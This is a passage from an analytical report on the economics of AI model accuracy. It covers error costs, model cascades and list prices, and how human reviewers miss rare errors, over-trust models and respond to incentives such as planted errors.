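| 100% | $5 | −$0.085 |
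| 99% | $55 | $0.865 |
| 95% | $255 | $4.665 |
| 80% | $1,005 | $18.915 |

The cheaper model costs less overall only if the reviewer misses fewer than about one error in 1,100. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, the cheaper model costs $22.12 a document and the more expensive one $3.21. When errors are expensive, the value of accuracy therefore depends mostly on how many errors reviewers catch, and a firm that assumes they catch all of them will choose the wrong model.

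The table uses the same detection rate for both models, which may unduly favor the more expensive one if reviewers lose concentration when errors are rare. But even without review, the more expensive model would cost $5.21 a document, less than a quarter of the cost of the cheaper model with a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors.

### Delay, abstention and the price of a mistake

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add two more costs to the fee and the errors. One is latency, the time the model takes to answer. The other is abstention, when the model declines to answer and leaves the item to someone else. In the symbols used here, with L for minutes of waiting, w for the price of a minute, a for the share of items the model declines and h for the cost of each one declined, an item costs

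f + wL + qc + ah

where q counts only wrong answers the model actually gave. The best model is the one for which this sum is smallest. Engineers more often plot accuracy against price and discard any model that another beats on both. That leaves a shortlist with no way to choose between a cheap, careless model and a dear, careful one, whereas a price on errors picks a single winner.

Latency can matter more than the fee. If the 99.9 percent model takes half a minute longer per document and an employee paid $1 a minute waits for it, the extra cost per document rises from 18 to 68 cents, and the critical price of error rises from $9.47 to $35.79. The delay adds no cost if the model processes the documents overnight, when nobody is waiting.

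Letting a model decline some documents can save more money than it costs. Suppose the 98 percent model declines 100 of the 10,000 documents and would have got half of them wrong. Handling those 100 by hand at $5 each adds 5 cents per document across all 10,000, while avoiding 50 errors at $25 each saves 12.5 cents per document.

The hard part is estimating c, the cost of an error. Zellinger and Thomson define it as the sum that would leave the firm indifferent to whether the error occurs, and they use medical diagnosis as an example. A malpractice suit costs about $500,000, and two thirds of suits follow a genuine error. A doctor faces one suit in roughly 100,000 diagnoses and makes an error in about one in 100. The chance that an error leads to a suit is therefore about 1 in 1,500, which puts the cost of an error at $333. This figure covers only what the doctor or insurer loses in malpractice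 suits and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that used it as c would check too few diagnoses.

### What the tests on mathematics found

Zellinger and Thomson tried the method on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. They compared three models that reason at length before answering (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B) with three that do not (GPT-4.1 and two of Meta's Llama models). The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

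If waiting costs nothing, the reasoning models are the better buy once the cost of an error passes a certain threshold. The threshold is $0.01 in the paper's summary but $0.20 in its results section and in *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (Zellinger, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments. The larger figure is probably right, and even that is very low. An error that takes someone only five minutes to redo costs $0.25 at a wage of $3 an hour.

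When waiting also has a cost, an error must cost considerably more before a reasoning model is the better choice. Reasoning models were generally better when an error cost more than $10, as long as a minute of waiting cost no more than $5. When waiting cost $10 a minute, the paper gives the threshold as $10 an error in one place and $100 in another.

From these results Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating real work should usually buy the most powerful model available, because a query costs only cents, compared with dollars for a mistake. Developers have since replaced the models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, but a more serious limit is that the results come from very hard problems, where the wide gap in error rates between weak and strong models makes the critical price low. Between 98 and 99.9 percent accuracy the gap is only 1.9 points, and every extra cent in fees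 raises the critical price by 53 cents. The advice still holds for invoices if a wrong payment costs $205, but it would not hold for labelling photographs.

### Trying the cheap model first

A firm can combine models in a cascade, where a small model processes every item first. Only the items it answers with low confidence go to a larger model.

Suppose the 98 percent model processes 10,000 documents and the 1,000 with the lowest confidence scores go to the 99.9 percent model. If those 1,000 contain 160 of the first model's 200 errors, 40 errors remain in the rest. The 99.9 percent model would make 10 errors in all 10,000 documents, and in the worst case all 10 are among the 1,000 it receives. The cascade then makes 50 errors, a rate of 0.5 percent, at an average fee of 4 cents per document. Without human review, its total cost is lower than that of the 98 percent model alone if an error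 costs more than $1.33, and lower than that of the 99.9 percent model alone if an error costs less than $40. If the 1,000 documents were chosen at random instead, 181 errors would remain.

So a cascade needs a small model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones, even if it isn't especially accurate. Zellinger and Thomson put each of the three non-reasoning models in front of Qwen3, asked the smaller model to judge its own answers, set the cut-off on 250 questions and tested the result on another 250. Qwen3 alone usually beat the cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents if waiting was free, $10 if waiting cost 50 cents a minute, and $1,000 if it cost $10 a minute. The exception was the cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat Qwen3 alone in most of the cases tested, including some where an error cost $10,000. That Llama model did worse on its own than a smaller one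 but was better at detecting its own mistakes. It also graded all the answers, which could have biased the results in its favor, though it was given the correct answers when grading.

Later tests appear more favorable to cascades, partly because they measure something different. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) compares systems with the same budget. On five benchmarks, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model the budget allowed. But a firm that loses $205 on each error has no reason to keep to such a budget when a few more cents would buy the better model for every item.

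*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) compared a cascade with the larger model alone on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The cascade got 97.95 percent right, against 97.88 percent for the larger model, and divided fees by 2.19. On a 20-cent fee, that would save 11 cents an item. But the test is too small to show that accuracy held up, because the cascade could be 0.15 percentage points worse within the margin of error. At $205 an error, that difference would cost 31 cents an item, nearly three times the saving. A follow-up on 2,500 questions tested a trained router, a program that chooses a model based on the question's text. It was no more accurate than a random mix of the two models at the same cost (96.28 against 96.32 percent).

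Cascades have also cut fees in grading, where a model scores other models' answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades matched the best language model on seven sets of grading tasks at 5.6 to 46.8 percent of its cost. Gains in accuracy were small, and on some comparisons the cascade did worse. One likely reason is that models tend to fail on the same items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast decision models, reports that when such a model was most confidently wrong, larger models gave the same wrong answer about 96 percent of the time. A cascade would not pass those items on, because the small model is confident about them, and passing them on would rarely help.

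On this evidence, a cascade saves money at about the same accuracy, but it is a poor way to get from 98 to 99.9 percent because it doesn't catch mistakes the first model makes with high confidence.

### The price of a correct answer

Another popular measure makes cheap models look much better. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If a model succeeds half the time, it needs two attempts on average, so a correct answer costs twice the fee. In the symbols used here, the cost-of-pass is f/(1 − q), which is 2.04 cents for the 98 percent model and 20.02 cents for the 99.9 percent model. By this measure, the 98 percent model is almost ten times cheaper, however much an error costs.

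The formula leaves out the harm done by wrong answers and the work of finding out which answers are right. If a person checks every attempt for $2 and the model tries again after each failure, a correct document costs $2.06 with the cheaper model and $2.20 with the more expensive one. The cheaper model's tenfold price advantage shrinks to 7 percent, and it disappears if the more expensive model can be used without checks.

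Zellinger and Thomson object that attempts at the same question are not independent, because a model that misreads an invoice once will probably misread it again. The objection is fair when a firm puts its average accuracy into the formula. Erol and colleagues partly avoid the problem by estimating the success rate for each question separately, so a question the model never gets right has an infinite cost-of-pass.

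They then let a human expert take any question that the expert can answer more cheaply than the model. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the average cost per problem is $15.33 with the small Llama 3.1 8B model available and $2.03 with o3-mini. Most of that difference is the expert's pay for problems the small model could not solve. On easy school problems, the average is between 11 and 22 cents for all ten models. This supports the case for using more expensive models on hard work, since they reduce spending on the expert. The calculation assumes that the firm knows in advance which problems to give to the expert.

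The measure suits tasks that a computer can check for free, such as code with a complete set of tests. Erol and colleagues also found that two common ways to raise accuracy, voting among several answers and asking the model to revise its own answer, rarely justified their cost. A firm whose errors are expensive could conclude the opposite from the same data.

### A help desk that can live with 81.5 percent

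For some work, a model saves money even at accuracies far below 98 percent. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, an undated guide for developers, gives the example of a help desk that uses a model to answer customers. Each case the model solves saves $20 of a person's work. When the model fails, it usually passes the customer to a person unnecessarily, which costs $40. In 5 percent of failures, the customer leaves for good, which costs $1,000.

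The average failure costs $88, because 95 percent of failures cost $40 and the 5 percent that drive a customer away cost $1,000. Each success is worth $20, so the help desk breaks even at 88/108, or 81.5 percent accuracy. The break-even point would be 66.7 percent if no failures drove customers away, and 87.2 percent if one in ten did. OpenAI accordingly judged that 85 percent could be acceptable if the failures were mostly early transfers to a person. It kept people in charge of fraud cases, where a wrong decision costs much more.

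The break-even point shows whether the help desk should use a model at all, but not which model to buy. Turning a failure into a success is worth $108, because it saves $88 and earns $20, so going from 98 to 99.9 percent accuracy is worth $2.05 a case. Even though the help desk would break even at 81.5 percent, it should still pay another 18 cents for 99.9 percent.

### Prices in late 2026

The argument for the better model depends on review labour costing more than the model, and for short documents it costs far more. Bien gives list prices for two current models in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, where a token is a word or part of one. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, costs $1 and $3.

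Suppose an invoice takes 2,000 tokens to read and 200 to answer. Opus 5.5 would process it for 1.2 cents and Ergo for about a quarter of a cent. If Opus first reasoned for another 5,000 tokens, it would cost 11.2 cents. The 20 cents in the running example is therefore somewhat high for an invoice. Without the extra reasoning, Opus would read all 10,000 documents for $120, while full review costs $20,000.

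The choice between models is closer for longer jobs, which cost more. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the model's training. Ergo solved 65.4 percent at the first attempt, at an average cost of $1.41 a task, and Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 percent. At list prices, Opus costs four times as much as Ergo per token read and nearly seven times as much per token written. If Opus used as many tokens as Ergo, it would cost between about $5.60 and $9.40 a task, and the critical price of error would be between about $21 and $40. On that assumption, Opus is cheaper overall if a failed task costs more than about 40 minutes of an engineer's time at $1 a minute.

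The answer depends on the test, however. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Amazon measured scores of 74.2 percent for Ergo and 71.3 percent for Opus 5.5. If Ergo also costs less on that benchmark, Opus would not be worth paying for there, however much an error costs.

Amazon's figures also show that waiting can cost far more than a difference in model fees. On the internal test, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost 17 cents more per task than Ergo and took 7.4 minutes longer. If an engineer whose time costs $1 a minute waited for the result, the extra delay would cost $7.40, more than forty times the difference in fees.

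Bien ran Ergo and Opus 5.5 on one real job, turning a podcast transcript into a summary with links. Opus cost $1.04 and produced 32 verified links, while Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and produced 20. Opus's 12 extra links cost 6 or 7 cents each, about the price of four seconds of a person's time at $1 a minute. Each model ran only once, so the link counts could easily differ next time, but the prices are typical of a job that takes a model a few minutes.

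### When fees dominate

The premise looks doubtful at AI laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users at $23,000 a day, and Emberson reports the growth in use in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, so these figures overstate its costs and are closer to what an outside firm would pay for the same use.

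The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The spending therefore works out at very roughly $50 an hour, close to the reviewer's $60 an hour in the running example. The researchers seem to think it worthwhile. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But at this scale, a model that did the same work at a tenth of the price would save more than $2,000 per researcher per day, which makes the choice of model a serious budget question.

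Model fees also outweigh the cost of errors when each error costs little. Suppose a firm sorts a million customer comments by topic and loses 10 cents on each one it misplaces. The 99.9 percent model would prevent 19,000 errors, saving $1,900, but add $180,000 in fees. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) addresses this kind of bulk work, where a user might gladly pay half the price for answers that match the best model's 90 percent of the time. It puts the cost of a single pass over a few very long documents at hundreds of dollars. That looks high for late 2026, since Opus 5.5 would read a thousand pages of 500 tokens each for $2, but a firm that has many thousands of such documents, or reads them repeatedly, would still spend a lot.

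A very quick check has the same effect. If a reviewer could confirm an invoice in six seconds, for 10 cents, and still catch every error, the cheaper model with full review would cost 22 cents a document. The more expensive model would cost 30.5 cents with review, or 40.5 cents without review if each error costs $205. Firms sometimes use a second model as the reviewer to make checks this cheap, but its fees add to the total. In one of Lijo's tests, a cheap drafting model with an AI reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as a single stronger model.

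## Whether reviewers catch errors that are rare

The calculations so far treat the detection rate, s, as fixed. They assume that a reviewer who catches 80 percent of the 98 percent model's errors, which occur once in every 50 documents, also catches 80 percent of the 99.9 percent model's, which occur once in every 1,000. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, review is worth less with an accurate model than those calculations suggest.

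### How good a reviewer has to be

Without review, the 99.9 percent model gets 10 documents in 10,000 wrong. The 98 percent model gets 200 wrong, so its reviewer has to catch at least 190 of them, or 95 percent, to do as well. In general, a reviewed model with error rate q₁ matches an unreviewed model with error rate q₂ when

s ≥ 1 − q₂/q₁

To reach 99.9 percent accuracy, a reviewer must catch 90 percent of the errors from a model that is 99 percent accurate, and 99 percent of the errors from one that is 90 percent accurate. The required rate is higher if the reviewer sometimes changes a right answer to a wrong one. A reviewer of the 98 percent model who spoiled only 5 of the 9,800 correct documents would have to catch 97.5 percent of the errors.

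Reviewers can miss rare errors for three reasons. Some look carefully but fail to notice an error because they so seldom see one. Some look less carefully because they think the model makes fewer mistakes than it does. Others know how often it errs but gain too little from finding a mistake to make the effort. These problems need different remedies. Telling reviewers the true error rate helps those who trust the model too much, but not those who have too little to gain from looking.

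### Rare targets in visual search

Most of the evidence on whether people miss rare errors comes from experiments with pictures. In the best-known experiment, from 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays somewhat like airport X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of displays that contain a target, which corresponds to q. Wolfe's team suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" give up each search a little sooner.

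Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) with 20 people who looked for tools among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Ten of them could not change their answers. In the hardest part, each of these ten searched 1,000 displays, 2 percent of which contained a tool. That made 10,000 displays and 200 targets in total, the same numbers as in the running example with the 98 percent model. They missed 31 percent of the targets, or about 62. When half the displays contained a tool, they missed 10 percent.

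The difference matters to a firm that tests its reviewers on a stack in which half the documents are wrong. If they catch 90 percent of those errors, the firm will expect them to miss 20 of the 98 percent model's 200 errors, but on these figures they would miss 62.

The other ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 10 percent of the rare tools. Many of the extra misses were therefore slips, in which people saw the tool just after answering. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that the effect disappears when people can correct themselves. That may be too strong, because misses still rose from 4 percent with common targets to 10 percent with rare ones, and a test on ten people could easily fail to confirm a real increase of that size. Even a 10 percent miss rate would let 20 errors through, twice as many as the 99.9 percent model makes without review.

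Researchers also disagree about whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that it explains missed tumours, since a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and people in their experiment spent under three seconds on each search. They also cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite later work that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) adds the detection of driving hazards and skin lesions to these examples. Breast screening is a close comparison because its rate of cancers, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four per 1,000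 women screened in North America, is between the two models' error rates.

The closest evidence on what happens when the error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent comes from a baggage-screening game that Mitroff later worked on. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players spotted 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If reviewers caught 27 percent of the 10 errors made by the 99.9 percent accurate model, full review would cost $20,000 and save about $540.

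In the game, though, illegal items as a whole were not rare, only particular kinds of them. So the result is better evidence about unusual kinds of error than about errors that are rare overall. A reviewer who often sees misread totals may keep catching them but miss an invoice where the model has swapped the supplier and the customer.

Boredom may partly explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each, with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of them. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Mind wandering was self-reported, but the explanation would apply just as well to a reviewer who has already read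 hundreds of correct invoices.

Researchers have found the effect hard to remove. Becker and colleagues list several methods that failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall, but the gap between common and rare targets remained.

The evidence on adding a second searcher is mixed. If two reviewers each caught 69 percent of errors independently, both would still miss 19 of the 200. A third would reduce that to 6, but three full reviews would cost $60,000. The later reviewers would also face fewer errors than the first, and the remaining errors would probably be harder to catch.

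Checking an invoice should be easier in some ways than these searches, because the reviewer knows which three fields to compare, has the original to compare them with, and can go back. Slips of the hand should therefore matter little. But wandering attention probably matters as much as in the laboratory, and a misread total has no distinctive shape to catch the eye. The 31 percent miss rate therefore shows how often people can miss rare targets, but it is not an estimate of how often reviewers miss errors in documents.

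### Believing the model is better than it is

Over-trust has a cost even when the reviewer is good at finding errors. Lijo calculates this cost for the graded search described earlier, in which k is the average time to find an error and q* = k/(c − r) is the review threshold. Suppose the reviewer believes that errors are m times rarer than they are. If the reviewer thinks the 98 percent accurate model is 99.9 percent accurate, m is 20.

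That reviewer stops k ln(m) minutes too early on each document. The share of documents that escape with an error rises from q* to mq*, and each extra escape costs c − r. The extra escapes therefore cost (m − 1)q*(c − r), which equals k(m − 1). Subtracting the time saved gives the net loss per document:

k(m − 1 − ln m)

In the high-stakes case, an escaped error costs $5,005, k is two minutes and a minute costs $1. A reviewer who knows the true error rate of 2 percent spends 7.8 minutes on each document, while one who believes it is 0.1 percent spends 1.8. Over 10,000 documents, the second reviewer saves about 1,000 hours but lets 80 errors escape instead of 4. The net loss is $32 a document, or $320,000 in all, though a manager who looked only at the hours would see a large improvement.

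The formula holds only if the true error rate is more than m times the threshold. Otherwise the over-trusting reviewer stops checking, and the loss is smaller. When an escaped error costs $205, the threshold is 1 percent, and wrongly dropping review of the 98 percent model costs 61 cents a document. Over-trust therefore costs the most when errors are expensive. It also costs far more than overestimating the error rate. In the $5,005 case, a reviewer who thought errors were twenty times more common than they are would waste only about $4 a document.

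Reviewers' own experience can easily lead them to trust a model too much. If a model is 98 percent accurate, someone who reads 50 documents has a 36 percent chance of seeing no errors. Reviewers also can't record the errors they miss, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. A reviewer who catches 69 percent of this model's errors will find 138 of the 200 in 10,000 documents and may conclude that the model is 98.6 percent accurate.

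Lijo also tested the effect of a false belief in the 540-session experiment with AI reviewers described earlier. The experiment's results are not direct evidence about people. In this test, 12 of the 40 drafts (30 percent) had one wrong figure.

The reviewer caught all 12 wrong figures when Lijo gave it the true error rate. When Lijo told it that only 3 percent of drafts were wrong, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and let wrong figures through in 9 briefs (22.5 percent). Based on the times stated in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later trouble.

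The reviewer's decisions were sensible given its estimate of 3 percent, which is below the 4.5 percent at which a full check broke even. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed the error, and it missed errors only in reviews in which it had not looked at such a line.

Warning the reviewer hardly helped. In a third version, Lijo also told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3 percent figure as unverified but then checked nothing, and 7 wrong figures got through. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection but warning about it did not. A firm might therefore do better to hide a vendor's accuracy figure from the reviewer than to add a caution to it.

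Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run, but the drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so there were no natural errors to test. The experiment also doesn't show whether AI reviewers have their own low-prevalence effect, because none of the drafts were wrong in the condition with a 2 percent error rate.

Evidence on people is less direct. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled badly. Lijo reports that consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time, while those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6 percent of the time. A third group, who also received an overview of how to write prompts, took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. Too much trust in GPT-4 would explain this pattern, but so would low stakes, since a wrong answer in an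 experiment has few consequences for the consultant. As Lijo notes, the published data cannot separate the two explanations.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The same people also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. Reduced effort is therefore not always a sign of over-trust, since a reviewer may skip the careful reading and still overrule the model too often.

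If people do trust AI too much, buying a better model can make results worse. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited time among projects done with AI. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly spends less time on each project, completes more projects, and achieves more overall. A worker who overrates the AI cuts the time per project too far, and total output can fall over some range of improvement. Underrating the AI only slows the gains. This is a theoretical result, but it agrees with Lijo's calculation that overrating a model is more dangerous than underrating it.

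### Paying people to find very little

A reviewer who knows the true error rate may still have little incentive to check for errors. Bastani and Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A firm may then reasonably delay adopting the better system, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

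In the running example, suppose a reviewer who approves a document without reading it saves two minutes, worth $2 to them. The firm can't see whether the reviewer has read it, so it pays a bonus for each document that turns out to be right. With the 98 percent model, reading a document raises the chance of the bonus by only 2 percentage points, so the bonus has to be $100 to make reading worthwhile. With the 99.9 percent model, reading raises the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, so the bonus has to be $2,000. Since the firm pays the bonus for nearly every document, the bill for 10,000 documents rises from $1 million to $20 million.

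Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove the general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the reviewer chooses an unobserved level of effort, which raises s but becomes increasingly burdensome. Pay depends only on which final outputs are right, and it can't be negative. If pay is linear in the number of right outputs and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, expected pay must be at least C/q to sustain a given level of effort, where the constant C depends on that level. Checking only a random sample doesn't avoid the problem, because the bonus must be larger to offset the smaller chance of a check.

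Yin and colleagues show that under any rule where pay rises with accuracy, expected pay must still grow without bound as q approaches zero. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the minimum is C ln(1/q), with a different constant C. This minimum rises by a factor of 1.8 between the 98 and 99.9 percent models, compared with 20 for linear pay.

A well-designed bonus can cost far less than $20 million. Suppose the firm pays nothing if 20 or more of the 10,000 documents are still wrong after review, and $2,000 for each wrong document fewer than 20. With the 99.9 percent model, a reviewer who catches everything earns $40,000 and one who reads nothing earns about $20,000, so the difference just covers the effort of reading. But to apply this rule, the firm has to know how many documents are still wrong. It would need a second, reliable check of them all, which would make the first reviewer unnecessary.

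The theorems also don't cover a bounty for each real error that the reviewer corrects. At $2,000 a correction, a careful reviewer of the 99.9 percent model's output would earn $20,000 on average, which is again enough to compensate for the effort. But that income would depend on correcting about ten errors in 333 hours of reading, and few people would want to be paid that way.

### Planting errors

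Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If a share ρ of the documents contain a planted error and the bonus is b, a risk-neutral reviewer raises their effort until the cost of a little more effort equals the increase it brings in the expected bonus per document, ρbs. The model's error rate does not appear in that condition, so the incentive stays the same however accurate the model becomes.

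Suppose one document in twenty contains a planted error and the bonus is $40. A reviewer then earns an average of $2 per document read with either model. For 10,000 real documents, the firm needs about 526 planted ones and pays about $21,000 in bonuses. That is far less than $20 million but slightly more than the ordinary cost of full review. Planted errors can ensure that the firm gets the review it pays for, but it still isn't worth paying $21,000 to find 10 errors that would cost $205 each.

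Airports already do something similar. Many countries require software that projects false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. Authorities use it mainly to train screeners and measure each one's performance. The same method would give a document firm an estimate of s.

Planted errors can also reduce the low-prevalence effect. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched for two rare letters, and adding planted targets with feedback raised detection of the real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. Another experiment suggested that the gain came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards also improved detection of rare targets, but that a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

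The benefit is narrow, however. When all the planted targets were of one kind, Becker and colleagues found no gain for the other kind. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at items resembling the letter that appeared most often. They inspected about as many of the 24 items as they did without planted targets (16.8 instead of 16.5). A firm that plants only misread totals may therefore draw attention to totals and away from suppliers' names. It also can't plant a kind of error it has never seen.

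Making the planted errors is also difficult. If reviewers can recognise them before reading the document, they can collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real errors that earlier reviewers corrected, because these look exactly like the model's own. But the 99.9 percent model produces only 10 such errors per 10,000 documents, and the firm needs 526. It would have to reuse old ones, take errors from a weaker model, or alter correct outputs by hand, and reviewers might learn to spot any of these. The firm must also make sure that planted errors the reviewer misses don't end up in its accounts.

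The method still outperformed the alternatives when Yin and colleagues assumed that reviewers could partly recognize which documents had planted errors, and so underestimated by 20 percent the chance that an ordinary document contained one. In their main tests, which used survey and protein data, it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 70 to 80 percent. The data were real, but the reviewers were simulated and responded to bonuses as the theory assumes.

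Attempts to help people detect rare targets have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

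### Skills that fade

Even a motivated reviewer with an accurate view of the model has to know what a right answer looks like. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails.

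Mitchell and colleagues also describe approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying attention to them. In one study they cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep practising the underlying work.

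The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, cites a study of endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. After they began using AI for some colonoscopies, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 percent of those they did without it, down from 28.4 percent. The study was observational, and others have since disputed, in correspondence, whether AI caused the decline.

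Bauer also calculates how much of the work people must do themselves to keep their skill. In the symbols used here, the share is 1/(1 + aq), where a measures how fast people learn from the AI's failures relative to how fast they forget. Bauer's figures are 75 percent for software development, where the AI fails 30 percent of the time, and 92 percent for radiology, where it fails 10 percent of the time. Both imply that a is close to 1. At that value, people would have to do about 98 percent of the work with the 98 percent model and 99.9 percent with the better one, which would defeat the purpose of having a model.

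The result is so extreme because Bauer assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. Reviewers can also learn from training cases, planted errors and documents they process from scratch. The argument's direction is still plausible for work that takes years to master, but it has little force for invoices, because people don't forget simple skills like reading a date.

### When a reviewer is worth keeping

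The table applies some of these detection rates to the running example, where each escaped error costs $205, and leaves out the model's fee. The rates come from visual search, so they illustrate a range and don't predict how many errors invoice reviewers would catch.

| Arrangement | Share of errors caught | Errors that escape in 10,000 | Expected cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% model, no review | None | 200 | $4.10 |
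| 98% model, reviewer as in rapid search | 69% | 62 | $3.34 |
| 98% model, reviewer as in correctable search | 90% | 20 | $2.50 |
| 98% model, reviewer who matches the better model | 95% | 10 | $2.30 |
| 99.9% model, reviewer as in the baggage game | 27% | 7 | $2.15 |
| 99.9% model, no review | None | 10 | $0.205 |

A firm that has only the 98 percent model should keep even the reviewer who misses 31 percent of errors, because review still saves 76 cents a document. If the firm can buy the 99.9 percent model instead, none of the reviewers in the table is worth the cost. Pairing the 98 percent model with a reviewer who catches 95 percent of its errors lets through as many errors as using the 99.9 percent model without review, at eleven times the expense before fees.

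Review costs more than it saves when s is below v/(q(c − r)), the review threshold rearranged. For the 98 percent model in the example, that is 50 percent. A reviewer who approves most documents unread but is paid for reading them could easily fall below it. Such a reviewer can also do harm if managers treat approval as proof that a document is correct and drop other safeguards. According to the Wharton summary, requiring a human in the loop without changing pay and accountability can create an illusion of control.

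Review is easier to justify when errors are expensive. If an escaped error costs $5,005, review of the 98 percent model pays for itself if reviewers catch just 2 percent of its errors, and review of the 99.9 percent model does if they catch 40 percent. A mediocre reviewer is then well worth having, although one who caught only 27 percent of the 99.9 percent model's errors would not be. Some reviewers may also be more useful than their detection rate suggests, because an invoice for a hundred times the usual amount is easier to notice than one that is a few dollars out.

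A second reason to keep a reviewer is that error rates can jump. If a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, a model that was 99.9 percent accurate might suddenly get half of that supplier's documents wrong. People are good at finding errors that common. In the 2005 experiment, participants missed only 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one. So a reviewer who would catch few of ten scattered mistakes might notice a breakdown within an hour. But the firm doesn't need to review every document to detect a breakdown. Reading a random 500 of the 10,000 documents would cost $1,000 instead of $20,000, and if half of them were suddenly wrong, the reviewer would probably see it in the first few.

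## Reviewing only the outputs most likely to be wrong

A reviewer who reads 500 of the 98 percent model's 10,000 documents at random will find about 10 of its 200 errors. If the firm could pick out the 500 documents most likely to be wrong, the reviewer might find nearly all the errors in the same 17 hours.

### Five hundred flagged documents

Suppose software flags 500 of the 10,000 documents, and these contain 190 of the 200 errors. As before, a check costs $2, a repair $5 and an escaped error $205, and the reviewer catches every error in the documents they check. Checking costs $1,000, repairs cost $950, and the 10 escaped errors cost $2,050. The total is $4,000, or 40 cents a document, compared with $2.10 for full review.

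The 9,500 documents that nobody reads are 99.9 percent accurate. Before fees, the weaker model with flags costs 40 cents a document and the better model without review costs 20.5 cents. Adding the fees assumed earlier, 2 cents for the weaker model and 20 cents for the better one, brings the totals to 42 cents and 40.5 cents, so the better model is cheaper by only 1.5 cents a document.

The result depends heavily on how many errors the flagged documents contain.

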